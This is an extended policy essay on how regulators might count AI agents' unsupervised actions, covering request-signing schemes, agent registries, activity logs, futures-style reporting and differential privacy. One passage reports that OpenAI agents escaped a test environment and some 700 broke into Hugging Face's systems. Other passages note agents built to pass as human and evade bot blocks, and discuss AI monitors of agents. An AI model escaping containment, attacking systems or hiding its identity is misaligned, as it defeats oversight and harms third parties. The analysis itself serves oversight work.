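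| Scheme | What it identifies | Standing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Message Signatures | Whoever holds a signing key | Published by the IETF in February 2024, for web requests of any kind |
| Web Bot Auth | The web address that publishes the key | IETF working-group draft |
| Workload signatures | A piece of software running in a company's systems | IETF working-group draft |
| Signature Agent card | The operator of a signing agent | Individual draft |
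| Agent Identity Registry System | An "autonomous entity" with a permanent number | Individual draft |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Agents in an organisation's own directory | Commercial product |
| Google's A2A agent cards | An agent, as its publisher describes it | In use, mainly on business platforms |

Only the first is a finished IETF standard, and it was not written for agents. Web Bot Auth applies that standard to automated traffic. The workload draft, which Sheffer (2026) circulated in April, applies it to software services that call one another, including across companies and clouds. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would add a description of the signer to Web Bot Auth, since a web address alone gives a website very little information about the signer.

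*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), the most ambitious of the individual drafts, would give each agent a permanent number that nobody may reassign or delete. Competing registrars would enrol agents and issue their credentials, much as companies compete to sell domain names, while a single operator kept the central record. At the two highest levels of assurance, each identity would need its own security chip or token, vouched for by the manufacturer, so creating a thousand false agents would mean buying a thousand devices. Software-only agents could register at a level labelled as weaker.

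The hardware requirement responds to a weakness in rival schemes. The similarly named Agent Identity Registry, a separate project, scores agents for trustworthiness and bases 15 per cent of the score on other agents' endorsements. An operator could create many agents to endorse one another, and Di Maio (2026), in a review posted to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, found no description of a defence against this.

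Drake's scheme would do less to regulate total autonomy. It makes identities scarce, but a single identity could still send any number of requests. It allows for a human operator but doesn't require one, so a regulator could have an agent's permanent number and no person to bill. Drake also lets no one revoke an identity, reasoning that an agent's past identity doesn't change when its credential expires. Credentials can lapse and relying parties can refuse the agent, but a government that wanted to shut an agent down would need some other means. State registries have a different purpose, and could issue codes tied to a responsible person.

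Company directories avoid many of these problems by covering less. An employer that lists its agents in Microsoft's directory already knows who owns them, and can withdraw them or apply its own access rules to them. Di Maio judges that this works well inside the organisation but doesn't extend to strangers on the open internet. The glass wholesaler would gain little from it unless the two companies made an arrangement. Google's agent cards can be used between companies, but they provide less than the card Chan and colleagues had in mind, because each agent's publisher describes what the agent can do and nobody checks the description. Di Maio counts at least seven initiatives competing with the project under review. The review relies largely on published descriptions, so it is a better guide to what the schemes' developers promise than to how the schemes perform.

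### How many products identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 prominent products as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented default of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI. Seven published a stable name and network addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

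The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* explains that the researchers relied on public information and did no experimental testing. Only four developers sent substantive comments. Some products may therefore identify themselves without documenting it. The figures also count products, not traffic, so seven out of 30 products could account for most agent requests or very few.

Some developers deliberately don't have their agents identify themselves. Browser Use advertises that its browser agent browses "like a human" and gets past systems that block bots. Perplexity argues that its assistant works just like a human assistant when it fetches a page for someone, so it needn't obey the instructions that websites leave for crawlers. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

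It is hard to measure unsupervised action from signatures, because a signature doesn't show whether a person reviewed the action. ChatGPT Agent, the only product that signed, asks the user to approve sensitive steps such as checkout. Comet, which did not sign, proceeds on its own once the user has started it, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. A shop that counted signed purchases at the end of 2025 would have recorded mostly purchases that a person had approved and missed many that no one had approved.

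Adoption has since grown. WorkOS lists Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser alongside ChatGPT Agent in Cloudflare's first group of signed agents. CHEQ, another vendor, reports that Shopify announced signing in May 2026 and that Google began signing its bots and crawlers in June. Vendors benefit when a protocol looks popular, and a crawler that only reads pages does not add to the number of unsupervised purchases. Still, if companies of this size sign their traffic, websites will have a stronger reason to install software that checks the signatures.

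### What a missing identifier means

A valid signature shows that an agent, or at least somebody using its key, sent the request, but a missing signature does not show that a person sent it. Meunier and Major state that a website learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, not even whether the sender is avoiding identification.

Suppose the wholesaler receives 1,000 orders a day and 200 of them carry valid signatures. Assuming no keys were stolen, agents placed at least 200 orders. If agents sign half of their orders, they placed 400, and if they sign only a fifth, they placed all 1,000. The wholesaler can't tell from its records which is true. If signed orders rise to 300 a day next month, agents might be buying more glass, or another developer might just have started to sign.

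Chan, Kolt and colleagues hope that pressure from large companies could spread agent IDs, much as browser warnings helped spread encrypted websites. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a browser can warn the user when a website has no certificate, whereas an agent without an ID may look exactly like a human customer. An ID can also put an agent at a disadvantage, since websites can block or slow down only the agents they recognise.

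Websites could reward signed agents, for example with a faster and more reliable connection built for software. They could also ask for an ID from any visitor who fails a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, but software increasingly passes these. Before a website could treat every unsigned visitor as human, it would need people to prove that they are human. Chan, Kolt and colleagues mention systems that would let people do this anonymously. But everyone who wants to buy a windscreen would have to do it, including people who have never used an agent.

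Banks are in a better position than shops because a bank already knows whose account a payment leaves, so it can attribute the payment to the insurer without any agent identifier. It just doesn't know whether a clerk or an agent sent the instruction. To find out, it could give the insurer separate credentials for staff and for agents, and require a signature on every instruction sent through the agents' channel. Its count for that channel would then be complete. But if the insurer let an agent use a clerk's login, the bank would record the payment as a person's.

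## Registries of agents

A signed order for a windscreen shows the glass wholesaler which web address the signing key belongs to, and little else. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, find the same limitation in today's agent protocols in general. These can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority. A registry is a maintained list that could supply those facts.

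With a registry, the wholesaler could look up the address and find an entry with the insurer's company number, a permitted scope (glass, up to $1,000 a day) and a status. With signatures alone, a thief who copies the insurer's key may be able to keep ordering for a day. If the registrar changed the entry's status to "suspended", every supplier that checked the registry would refuse the next order. However, suppliers would have to check before every order, so a failure at the registry could hold up every agent in the country.

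A registry might also help to measure total autonomy, because the agents on it can be counted. The governments now planning registries mostly want them for other reasons.

### What goes on the list

Suppose ten insurers each set up a claims agent using one of two competing products, both built on the same developer's model. On an ordinary day, the ten agents start 20,000 copies in total. A registry could have one entry, two, ten or 20,000, depending on whether it lists developers, products, deployments or copies.

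Registering developers is the cheapest option, and New York will do this for the developers of the largest models. But if ten insurers use one developer's agents to handle claims, the developer's entry can't state a different spending limit for each insurer. Withdrawing the entry would also stop claims handling at all ten on the same day, so a regulator would rarely do it. Registering products has much the same problems. Registering each running copy is too narrow, because many copies would finish their work before a registrar could process their entries.

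The deployment, meaning one insurer's claims agent as that insurer configured it, looks like the best unit to register. The insurer decides how much the agent may do alone, so a permitted scope makes sense for each deployment. A responsible person is easy to name, and a regulator can suspend one insurer's agent without affecting the other nine.

A registry that relies on firms to report their own agents only works if firms know what they have deployed. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now use agents that nobody approved, and that directors often do not know about them. They give no figures, but if they are even partly right, such a registry would miss many agents.

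Someone also has to check that agents are registered. Number plates work because police can see when a car lacks one, but a website can't tell that an agent is unregistered if it looks like a customer using Chrome. If the duty to register falls only on owners, those who comply will therefore mostly be the ones who would have behaved well anyway. Requiring businesses to refuse unregistered agents would give owners a reason to register, but every business would then have to pay for the checks.

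### Senator Warner's registry for consumer agents

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The official Senate record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the only sponsor. The bill is pending before the Senate's commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). His office's press release, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), describes "an FTC registry for trusted AI agents", to be run by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

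The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft mainly about competition, would give people the right to have an agent of their choice shop, post and change account settings for them on any platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Each platform would have to maintain an interface for these agents, on terms that don't discriminate between its own agent and its competitors'. An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use the interface.

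A provider could register simply by attesting that it meets the FTC's terms. The FTC, or an independent certification body it recognises, would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, but the draft doesn't require the agent to wait for the result. The FTC could set narrower terms for particular commercial settings, including what an agent may do there. The FTC could also remove a provider from the register for breaking the draft's duties, such as the duty not to benefit at the user's expense.

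The draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify or write standards for checking an agent's registration status and for communicating revocations in real time. If platforms adopted these standards, a thief would no longer have a day to use a stolen key.

Despite the press release, the draft would register providers, not agents. Firm A, with 100 agents, and firm B, with one, would each have one entry, as would a hobbyist who runs an agent only for herself. Providers wouldn't have to report how many agents they run or how much those agents do. Agents would have to record their actions in real time, but these records would be for the user, who could ask to see them or tell the agent to delete them.

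Platforms may turn away an agent whose provider hasn't registered, but they don't have to. The draft instead expects providers to register because a platform can't easily shut out a registered agent. This incentive only works for agents that want to use the special interface. Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the draft does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform "as" the user. Such an agent doesn't use the interface, so its provider has no need to register.

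The draft would let platforms set thresholds for the frequency and volume of an agent's requests, and charge a reasonable fee above them. To do this, a platform would have to meter what each agent does, which might produce a count as a side effect. The FTC might learn a lot from this data, but the draft only requires platforms to tell it about refusals of access and suspected breaches of their privacy and security standards.

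Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that anyone can yet do what the draft asks. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) points out that there is no reliable way to record why an agent acted as it did, and that when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. She thinks the plan could still work if the government pushes auditors and standards bodies to catch up. Her political objection is harder to fix. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies, and Goodman singles out the registration requirement as a provision that may assume agencies are more independent than they are. An agency that can remove a provider from the list can weaken that provider's access to every large platform in the country, and a president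 could exploit that power.

Davis Wright Tremaine are more concerned about liability. The bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised, so the registry would identify a provider without establishing that the provider has to pay. Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that Warner has also asked the Treasury how existing laws allocate liability when agents cause mistakes, fraud or other losses in finance.

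When he introduced the bill, Warner cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 of them carried out the attack, according to METR's investigation. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the incident shows that registration and authentication standards are relevant. But it seems a poor argument for this registry, because even a complete and accurate FTC list would not have included those agents. No consumer had authorised them to act, and they got in by exploiting vulnerabilities, not through an interface for shoppers.

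### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced a more ambitious plan for the state to give official digital identities to agents acting for people or companies, each with limited powers, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026). An agent might be able only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act within a financial limit.

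Unlike a signature, scopes of this kind would show whether an agent can act alone. If an agent may prepare a tax return but not submit it, then a person must have submitted it, though possibly without reading it. In a list of agents by scope, the number that can act alone would be a rough upper bound on how many could take unsupervised actions in the state's systems.

The bill that followed is much narrower. UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents*, which summarises ERR's reporting, quotes the economy minister, Liina Vahtras, as saying that the state no longer plans to give agents a separate digital identity. Instead, a person would register an additional "agent code" so that public and private information systems could distinguish her actions from those a program took on her behalf. A central database would show which agent acts for whom. The government dropped its initial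 idea of letting companies register agents and letting one person have several. Each individual could register only one at first.

A limit of one agent per person does not cap autonomy, because a single agent can file one form or thousands. It does limit what the registry could count, since with companies left out, none of the ten insurers' claims agents would appear.

Cybernetica, a company that helped to build Estonia's digital state, sent the government 11 pages of comments. It warned that the bill contained contradictions, wouldn't achieve its goals and might be dangerous. Cybernetica's development manager, Arne Ansper, argues that registration isn't enough, and that agents need authentication and signing as secure as Estonia's ID cards. He thinks giving agents broad powers with weaker protection would lower the security of the whole system. Any registry needs cryptographic verification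 as well, because an entry on a list doesn't prove that the program making a request is the one listed.

The association of Estonia's technology and telecoms companies also asked the government not to advance the bill in its current form. Its president, Ats Albre, complained that the bill leaves liability uncertain when an agent submits a user's data to the authorities. He thinks the user should remain responsible. No ministry had approved the bill by the deadline, although the State Chancellery had. Vahtras said the government might still revise it, and planned to send it to parliament in early November 2026.

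The Estonian bill has one advantage over Warner's for measuring the total, because it would mark agents' actions in the systems where they take effect. The tax authority could then count the returns that arrived under agent codes. But owners could let an agent log in as them, as with the clerk's login at the bank, and some will if a code gives the agent fewer powers than they have.

### China's codes, standards and targets

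On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued guidelines on AI agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a tiered system. High-risk sectors such as healthcare and public safety would face mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors would regulate themselves. The article also says the authorities plan a national registration platform that would assign digital IDs to agents.

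The platform would be the most ambitious registry in the world if it covered every agent, so it matters whether the claim is right. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the guidelines' four areas of measures, including standards and safety, but doesn't mention a platform. The summary is short, though, and could have left it out.

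City News Service's report may be imprecise, however. It gives a goal of 70 per cent adoption of agents across major industries by 2027, which appears to come from an earlier document by China's State Council (2025), *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见*, which sets out the country's "AI+" programme. The Chinese text sets a target of over 70 per cent for the combined use of new-generation smart devices, agents and similar applications, so phones could account for a good part of it. It lists the integration of AI into six key fields as a separate aim, and City News Service seems to have merged the two. The registration platform is therefore best treated as a press claim until it is confirmed in the text of the guidelines.

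The guidelines open by calling agents "an important form of artificial intelligence products and services", in a translation edited by the China newsletter Sinocism. If regulators think of agents as products, any registry will probably list products, and two hospitals that use the same product might share an entry.

On 26 June, China's market regulator released a national standard for connecting agents. Citing state television, Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that the standard has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and aims at unified identity management for all agents. A standard can specify the format of a code without specifying who must have one or who keeps the list. State television also promoted the standard as a way for companies to plug in ready-made components and launch products sooner.

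China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers but doesn't yet prescribe how an agent would prove its identity, or how anyone would establish its authority to act for a user, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* (2026). Cybernetica found the same gaps in Estonia's bill.

The plan sets a target of raising the adoption of smart devices and agents from 40 per cent in 2025 to more than 90 per cent by 2030, but does not specify how to calculate the combined figure. This target is a minimum, and a government that has promised to more than double adoption in five years is unlikely to use its registry to limit the total. It might still use a registry to see where agents are working. If the filings from high-risk sectors cover each deployment, they could provide a partial count of agents in hospitals before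 one is available for shops.

### Giving businesses a reason to check

Scholars have proposed registries that go further than any government's. Arbel and colleagues want the law to create the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. It would need identifiable human owners, but AI agents would run it. The owners would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions on to other agents.

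Every action by the A-corp would have to carry the certificate, and without it the law would treat the A-corp as having done nothing. This would give businesses a self-interested reason to check for the certificate. A wholesaler that shipped forty windscreens on an order without one would have no contract with the A-corp and might never get paid.

Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough, so they turn to legal mandates. A mandate would have to require agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them. If only agents had a duty, an owner could ignore it with little risk because nobody would be checking. A duty on businesses alone would have them checking for credentials that honest agents didn't have to carry. Even both duties together wouldn't catch an agent that passes for a human customer.

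An A-corp would also solve the problem of where one agent ends and another begins, if Arbel and colleagues are right about how it would develop. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so an AI manager would try to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their assets and go bankrupt. Those that survived would each behave like a single agent with coherent goals, and would respond to fines as a company does.

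This argument is about the long-run outcome. It is untested, and a badly run A-corp could do a lot of damage before it went bankrupt. A-corps would also be a strange tool for anyone worried about total autonomy, because they give agents their own assets and a legal form in which to act with very little human involvement. Registering them might make total autonomy easier to track but also much greater. Arbel and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the objections they answer.

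Blycha and colleagues would keep the agent as property. In their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, each AI system is a registered legal object tied to an identified legal person. Whenever the agent is about to act, software checks the action against machine-readable legal terms, and ending the agent's authority works as a "legal kill switch". They would require agents to be registered to take part in the economy and have organisations admit only registered agents.

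If every act passed through such a check, it would leave a record, and adding up the records would come close to a total. Checking every act would also require a legal checkpoint in every system that an agent might touch. Blycha and colleagues concede that the design still needs empirical validation and a formal account of the threats to it, and they list participants outside the framework as one of its limits.

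### Whether a registry yields a total

Vehicle registers, which countries have kept for decades, show the uses and limits of a registry. They help authorities count cars and find a car's owner after a crash. They don't record how far each car is driven or whether its driver is paying attention, so authorities that want to measure traffic put counters on the roads.

The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems is one such register. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a provider must register itself and its system before selling it for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system, but private companies generally need not, so a credit-scoring system bought by ten private banks would have only one entry. The Act lists uses by purpose, regardless of how far a system acts alone. The list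 includes pricing life and health insurance, for example, but not settling windscreen claims. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

India has come closer to counting traffic in one kind of market. A February 2025 circular from its securities regulator, SEBI, requires brokers to get a stock exchange's permission for each trading algorithm they offer to retail investors. Every order from such an algorithm must carry an exchange-issued identifier. The rules have applied to all brokers since April 2026. The exchange receives every order placed on it, so it can count the marked orders and trace each one to an algorithm and a broker.

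Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send more than ten orders a second. A program that stayed at that limit could send 225,000 orders in a trading day of six and a quarter hours without its own entry in the register. Many registered algorithms follow fixed rules and aren't AI agents, and the identifier doesn't show whether a person approved the trade.

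| Scheme | What one entry stands for | Who has to check | What the authority could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's draft | A provider of consumer agents | Nobody, though platforms may refuse the unregistered | Providers |
| Estonia's bill | One person's agent | Not settled | People with an agent, and actions under agent codes in the state's own systems |
| China's measures | Not settled, perhaps a product | Not settled | Filings in high-risk sectors |
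| A-corp | A company that agents run | Businesses that deal with it, under a mandate | Companies, and certified actions if somebody collected them |
| EU database | A system for a listed use | Market surveillance authorities | Systems on sale, and their use by public bodies |
| India's trading rules | A trading algorithm | Brokers and exchanges | Orders from registered algorithms |

None of these would give the total number of unsupervised actions, even for one sector. India comes closest because its exchanges count orders as they arrive and its registry shows whose they are. Most of what agents do doesn't pass through anything like an exchange. The ten insurers' agents send payments through several banks, order glass from dozens of suppliers and reject claims inside the insurers' own systems, where outsiders receive nothing they could count.

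## Activity logs and estimates of the total

Even when an agent rejects a claim inside an insurer's own systems, the software that runs the agent can record the claim, the decision and the time in an activity log, a stored record of what the agent received, produced and did. Many companies probably have some logs already, since common frameworks for building agents record certain actions. But companies mostly keep logs to find out why something went wrong, and turning ten insurers' logs into a total for the sector takes much more work.

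### What each party can record

The deployer runs the agent, so it can record the instructions, every tool call and reply, the reasoning the model writes out, and changes to the agent's memory. If a clerk approves a payment in the same software, the deployer can record that too. But it can't record what happens outside its own systems. For example, it can log that the agent ordered a windscreen, but not how the wholesaler handled the order. If the agent passes the order to another company's purchasing agent, the rest of the work appears only in that company's log.

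The wholesaler can record the order, the delivery and any return for all ten insurers, but it doesn't know what instructions the agents had or whether anyone checked the orders. Chan and colleagues expect services like this to keep logs anyway, to prevent abuse and improve their interfaces.

Some failures would be hard to explain from either log alone. If a flaw in a shared model made all ten insurers' agents order the wrong glass, each insurer might see a few returns and dismiss them. The wholesaler would see returns jump across ten customers in the same week, but it wouldn't know that their agents ran on the same model.

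Sometimes there is no log. AI companies increasingly offer business customers services that store no inputs or outputs, although Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google's version kept them for 72 hours. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop write in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that data would also be very hard to collect at scale if many people ran open-weight models on their own machines. A company that runs such a model on rented servers, however, still sends its data through the server's owner.

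### Monitoring without keeping records

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, and it doesn't require storing a record of them. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without keeping a log of the chat. An insurer's monitor might pause any payment above $1,000 until a person confirms it, or stop an agent that starts more than 20 sub-agents. Monitoring can also cover many agents together. Thousands of agents moving money quickly at the same time could overload a bank, even if each would be harmless on its own.

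This works best for clear rules that software can apply immediately. It would probably miss a slight bias in hiring, which might only show up in years of stored decisions. Some effects appear after the agent is gone, so Chan and colleagues think logs may have to be kept beyond that point. They also think investigators may have to combine the logs of two agents if one continued the other's work.

The monitors also have to be automated to keep up with the agents. Kolt discusses using AI agents to watch other agents, but warns that the watchers can fail in the same ways, and that monitoring identifies problems without preventing or penalising them.

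To count the actions an agent takes without review, a monitor could keep only a running tally and discard the details. An insurer could then report 7,800 unreviewed actions a day without storing any claims. But nobody could check that figure later, or recount the actions if the regulator decided that refusals above $500 needed their own category. A reasonable compromise would be to tally every action and store the details of a random one per cent, or 78 records a day.

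### From ten logs to one figure

The first step is to agree on categories. One insurer's software might log "claim closed" where another's logs "payment sent" and "customer notified", so the second would appear to do twice as much. Stein and colleagues suggest data that governments could request now, including how much companies in each industry use a model, what they use it for, and which tools their applications can reach. This data would be useful for showing where AI is in use, but not how many actions it takes.

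Technical standards may eventually help. Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (June 2026) that neither the international standard for AI logging nor its European counterpart was final. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft covers how to use risk management to identify which events to log. If each of the ten insurers identifies these events for itself, they could all comply and still produce logs that nobody can add together.

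The second step is to record whether a person reviewed each action, in more detail than a yes or no. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a "human in the loop" may set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of actions or inspect the result. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, that is, in the paper's terms, notification rather than control. An action counts as supervised only if a person reviewed it before it took effect, so the log entry for a payment, for example, should show when it was approved, when it was made, who approved it and what that person saw.

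An approval that comes in time can still be worthless, for example when a clerk approves four hundred actions an hour. A regulator could ask for the number of approvals per reviewer per hour and refuse to count those above some limit, but it is unclear what the limit should be. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that researchers are only beginning to study how people actually oversee AI at work. Until they know more, it would be safer to publish the total number of approvals and let readers judge how many involved real review.

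*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. If deployers follow this advice, unreviewed actions will increase partly because agents have improved. A rise in a sector's total would then be a reason to look more closely at that sector, but not evidence of neglect.

The third step is to remove double counting. When a claims agent orders a windscreen through another company's purchasing agent, the insurer, the purchasing company and the wholesaler each log an order for the same windscreen. If a third of the ten insurers' 78,000 unreviewed actions passed through a second deployer that also reported them, the reports would add up to 104,000.

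One solution is to count an action only when it leaves the chain of agents and reaches an outside party, so an agent's instruction to its own sub-agent would not count. Each counted action would get a reference number that every log repeats. Without shared reference numbers, an analyst would have to match records by time and amount, and might merge two separate $400 orders that arrived in the same minute. Somebody must be responsible for the report, and whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents would be a suitable choice, since the *Singapore Consensus* asks them to maintain oversight across the whole chain.

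Finally, somebody has to receive the counts and add them up. Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally compel businesses to answer its surveys. Voluntary reporting would be quicker to start, but the companies that volunteer may not be typical. A statistics office also doesn't tax or license anyone, so insurers would have less reason to understate their figures.

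### How the United States counts futures positions

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, has been doing something similar for years. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date, and the CFTC wants to know whether one trader is building up a dangerously large share of a market. Exchanges report to it how many contracts each clearing member, a firm that settles trades, holds for its customers. But if a firm holds 2,450 contracts, they could belong to one customer or hundreds, and one trader could hold large positions through several firms.

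The CFTC sets a reporting level for each market, from 25 contracts to over 1,000. If a customer's position for any one expiry month is at or above that level at the end of the day, the broker or clearing member must report the customer's whole position in that commodity. The firm must also identify who controls the account. The CFTC may then require the trader to fill in a more detailed form, and it uses the form and the firm's identification to combine related accounts.

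The CFTC then compares the large positions a clearing member reports with the total the exchange reports for the same firm. If the large positions add up to more than the total, something is wrong. It also looks suspicious if the total is many times the reporting level but the firm reports few or no large traders. In either case, the CFTC asks the exchange about the discrepancy. Firms are also subject to audits on their premises.

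The CFTC publishes totals from this system every week, and the law generally forbids it to disclose any one trader's position. The system leaves out small traders, but the CFTC has in the past estimated that the reported positions make up 70 to 90 per cent of all open contracts in a typical market.

A version for agents could start with banks. Each bank would report any customer whose agents sent more than, say, 1,000 unreviewed payment instructions a day, and the authority would add up the numbers for an insurer with accounts at different banks. Someone whose agent pays her household bills would never be reported. An insurer might spread its payments over several subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but the authority could add up the subsidiaries' numbers if it knew who controlled them.

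The comparison has limits. Futures contracts in one market are interchangeable, but payments may be very different from one another. The CFTC also doesn't need to know whether a person or a program decided on a trade. Most importantly, its cross-check relies on an exchange's independent total. Banks have something close to an independent total for payments, but no outside party has a total for rejected insurance claims.

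A common format takes time even in a mature system. Until 2024, firms had to send their reports in 80-character records. According to CME Group's *Position Reporting Under CFTC Part 17*, the CFTC introduced a modern format in April 2024 and gave firms two years to comply.

### What European law requires firms to record

The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires AI logs, but only for high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring of it after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

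The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and insurers covered by EU financial rules keep them with their other financial records. Six months may be too short if a problem is discovered a year later. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. If an insurer rents its agent from a software firm, the firm may hold the logs instead.

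Companies that keep logs can't always use them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the relevant AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

The Act doesn't generally require deployers to send counts of actions to a body that could add them up. One exception is police use of AI to identify people from recorded images, which deployers must report each year to two authorities. One report may cover several deployments. For systems that identify people remotely, the logs must also name the people who verified the results. These rules cover a very small part of what AI systems do, but they combine a named reviewer with regular reporting. The EU could extend the same approach to other decisions, such as refusals of credit.

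### Whether counting agents means watching people

An agent that reads a person's email, books their medical appointments and pays their bills produces a detailed log of their private life. Chan and colleagues warn that information about agents could become equivalent to information about their users. Agent information could also be easier to collect than information about people, because so much activity passes through a few deployers. A government that could search these logs could find everyone who had used an agent to book a train to a protest.

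This is a strong objection to a central store of detailed logs but a much weaker one to publishing counts. Counts can still reveal information about a single business or person. If a town has only one clinic, the number of clinic appointments that agents booked in the town is that clinic's own figure. If a total falls by 60 when one person leaves a service, anyone who knows she left can guess how much she used it.

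Differential privacy is a way to limit such guesses by adding random noise before publication. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's records makes any published result at most *e*^ε times more or less likely, where *e* is about 2.72 and ε is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε gives more protection. One standard method takes the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of

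*b* = Δ/ε

where Δ is the most that one person can add to the count.

Suppose each user adds at most 100 actions and ε is 1. The noise then has a scale of 100, so the published figure is off by 100 on average, and by less than 300 about 95 per cent of the time. If the true total is 10 million, an error of 100 is one part in 100,000. Each user is fairly well protected. A snoop who thought there was an even chance that someone's records were in the data could not use the published total alone to raise that estimate above about 73 per cent.

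The cap of 100 distorts the total more than the noise does. An insurer with 7,800 unreviewed actions a day would count as 100, and the ten insurers together as 1,000 rather than 78,000. Since heavy users may account for most unsupervised actions, the total could be far too low. The authority could count businesses separately with a cap of 10,000. The noise would then have a scale of 10,000, which is 0.1 per cent of 10 million but about 13 per cent of the insurers' total. For a single sector, it may be better to publish the exact sum, as the CFTC does, and withhold it where only one or two firms contribute.

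Repeated publication also weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest accounting, 52 weekly totals at ε = 1 give a combined parameter of 52, which is hardly any protection. Keeping the parameter at 1 for the whole year would require weekly noise with a scale of 5,200, still only about 0.05 per cent of 10 million. Publishing separate tables causes the same problem, because one user's actions can appear in several of them. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes this problem for users who contribute many conversations to a dataset.

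Companies already publish aggregates from their own logs. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, using what it calls a privacy-preserving method. A method with that label doesn't always come with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Urania* (2025), which proposes a differentially private way to summarise chatbot use, finds that the earlier methods it reviews offered no such guarantee.

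Noise in the published total doesn't protect users from whoever holds the original records. But the authority doesn't need those records. Each of 1,000 deployers could add noise of scale 100 to its own total and send only the result. The errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 4,500 in a total of 10 million. Each deployer would still know what its users did, but it usually knows that anyway.

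Checking whether deployers count honestly is harder, because someone has to look at real records. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records each party can see, and in how much detail. A regulator might normally see only totals, and get an identifiable log only if it shows a compelling need and an independent adjudicator agrees. An auditor could see a random sample of 200 records with the names removed. If one in twenty "reviewed" marks were false, the sample would contain about ten false marks, though the auditor would still have to recognise them.

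Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the data. An independent custodian would keep the logs out of the government's hands, but a single store of everyone's logs would be an obvious target for thieves. The custodian could instead hold only a daily digest of each deployer's log, like the digest that protects a signed order. If the insurer altered a record after a scandal, the log would no longer match the digest, which would reveal the change. A match wouldn't show that the original record was true.

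Companies also have a commercial objection. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could use figures on AI use by industry or region to find unserved customers. But they add that limited publication might promote competition, and that full confidentiality can create conflicts of interest between commercial activity and public safety. Sector totals published a few months late would reveal very little to competitors.

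### Estimating what is missing

An authority that adds up reports will miss deployers that never report, but it can estimate their number from two independent samples, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose a survey of businesses finds 600 deployers of agents in a sector, and bank records reveal 500. When the authority compares the lists, 300 names are on both. So the survey found 300 of the banks' 500, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all deployers, there must be 600/0.6 = 1,000 of them. In general, for samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ with *m* in common, the estimate is

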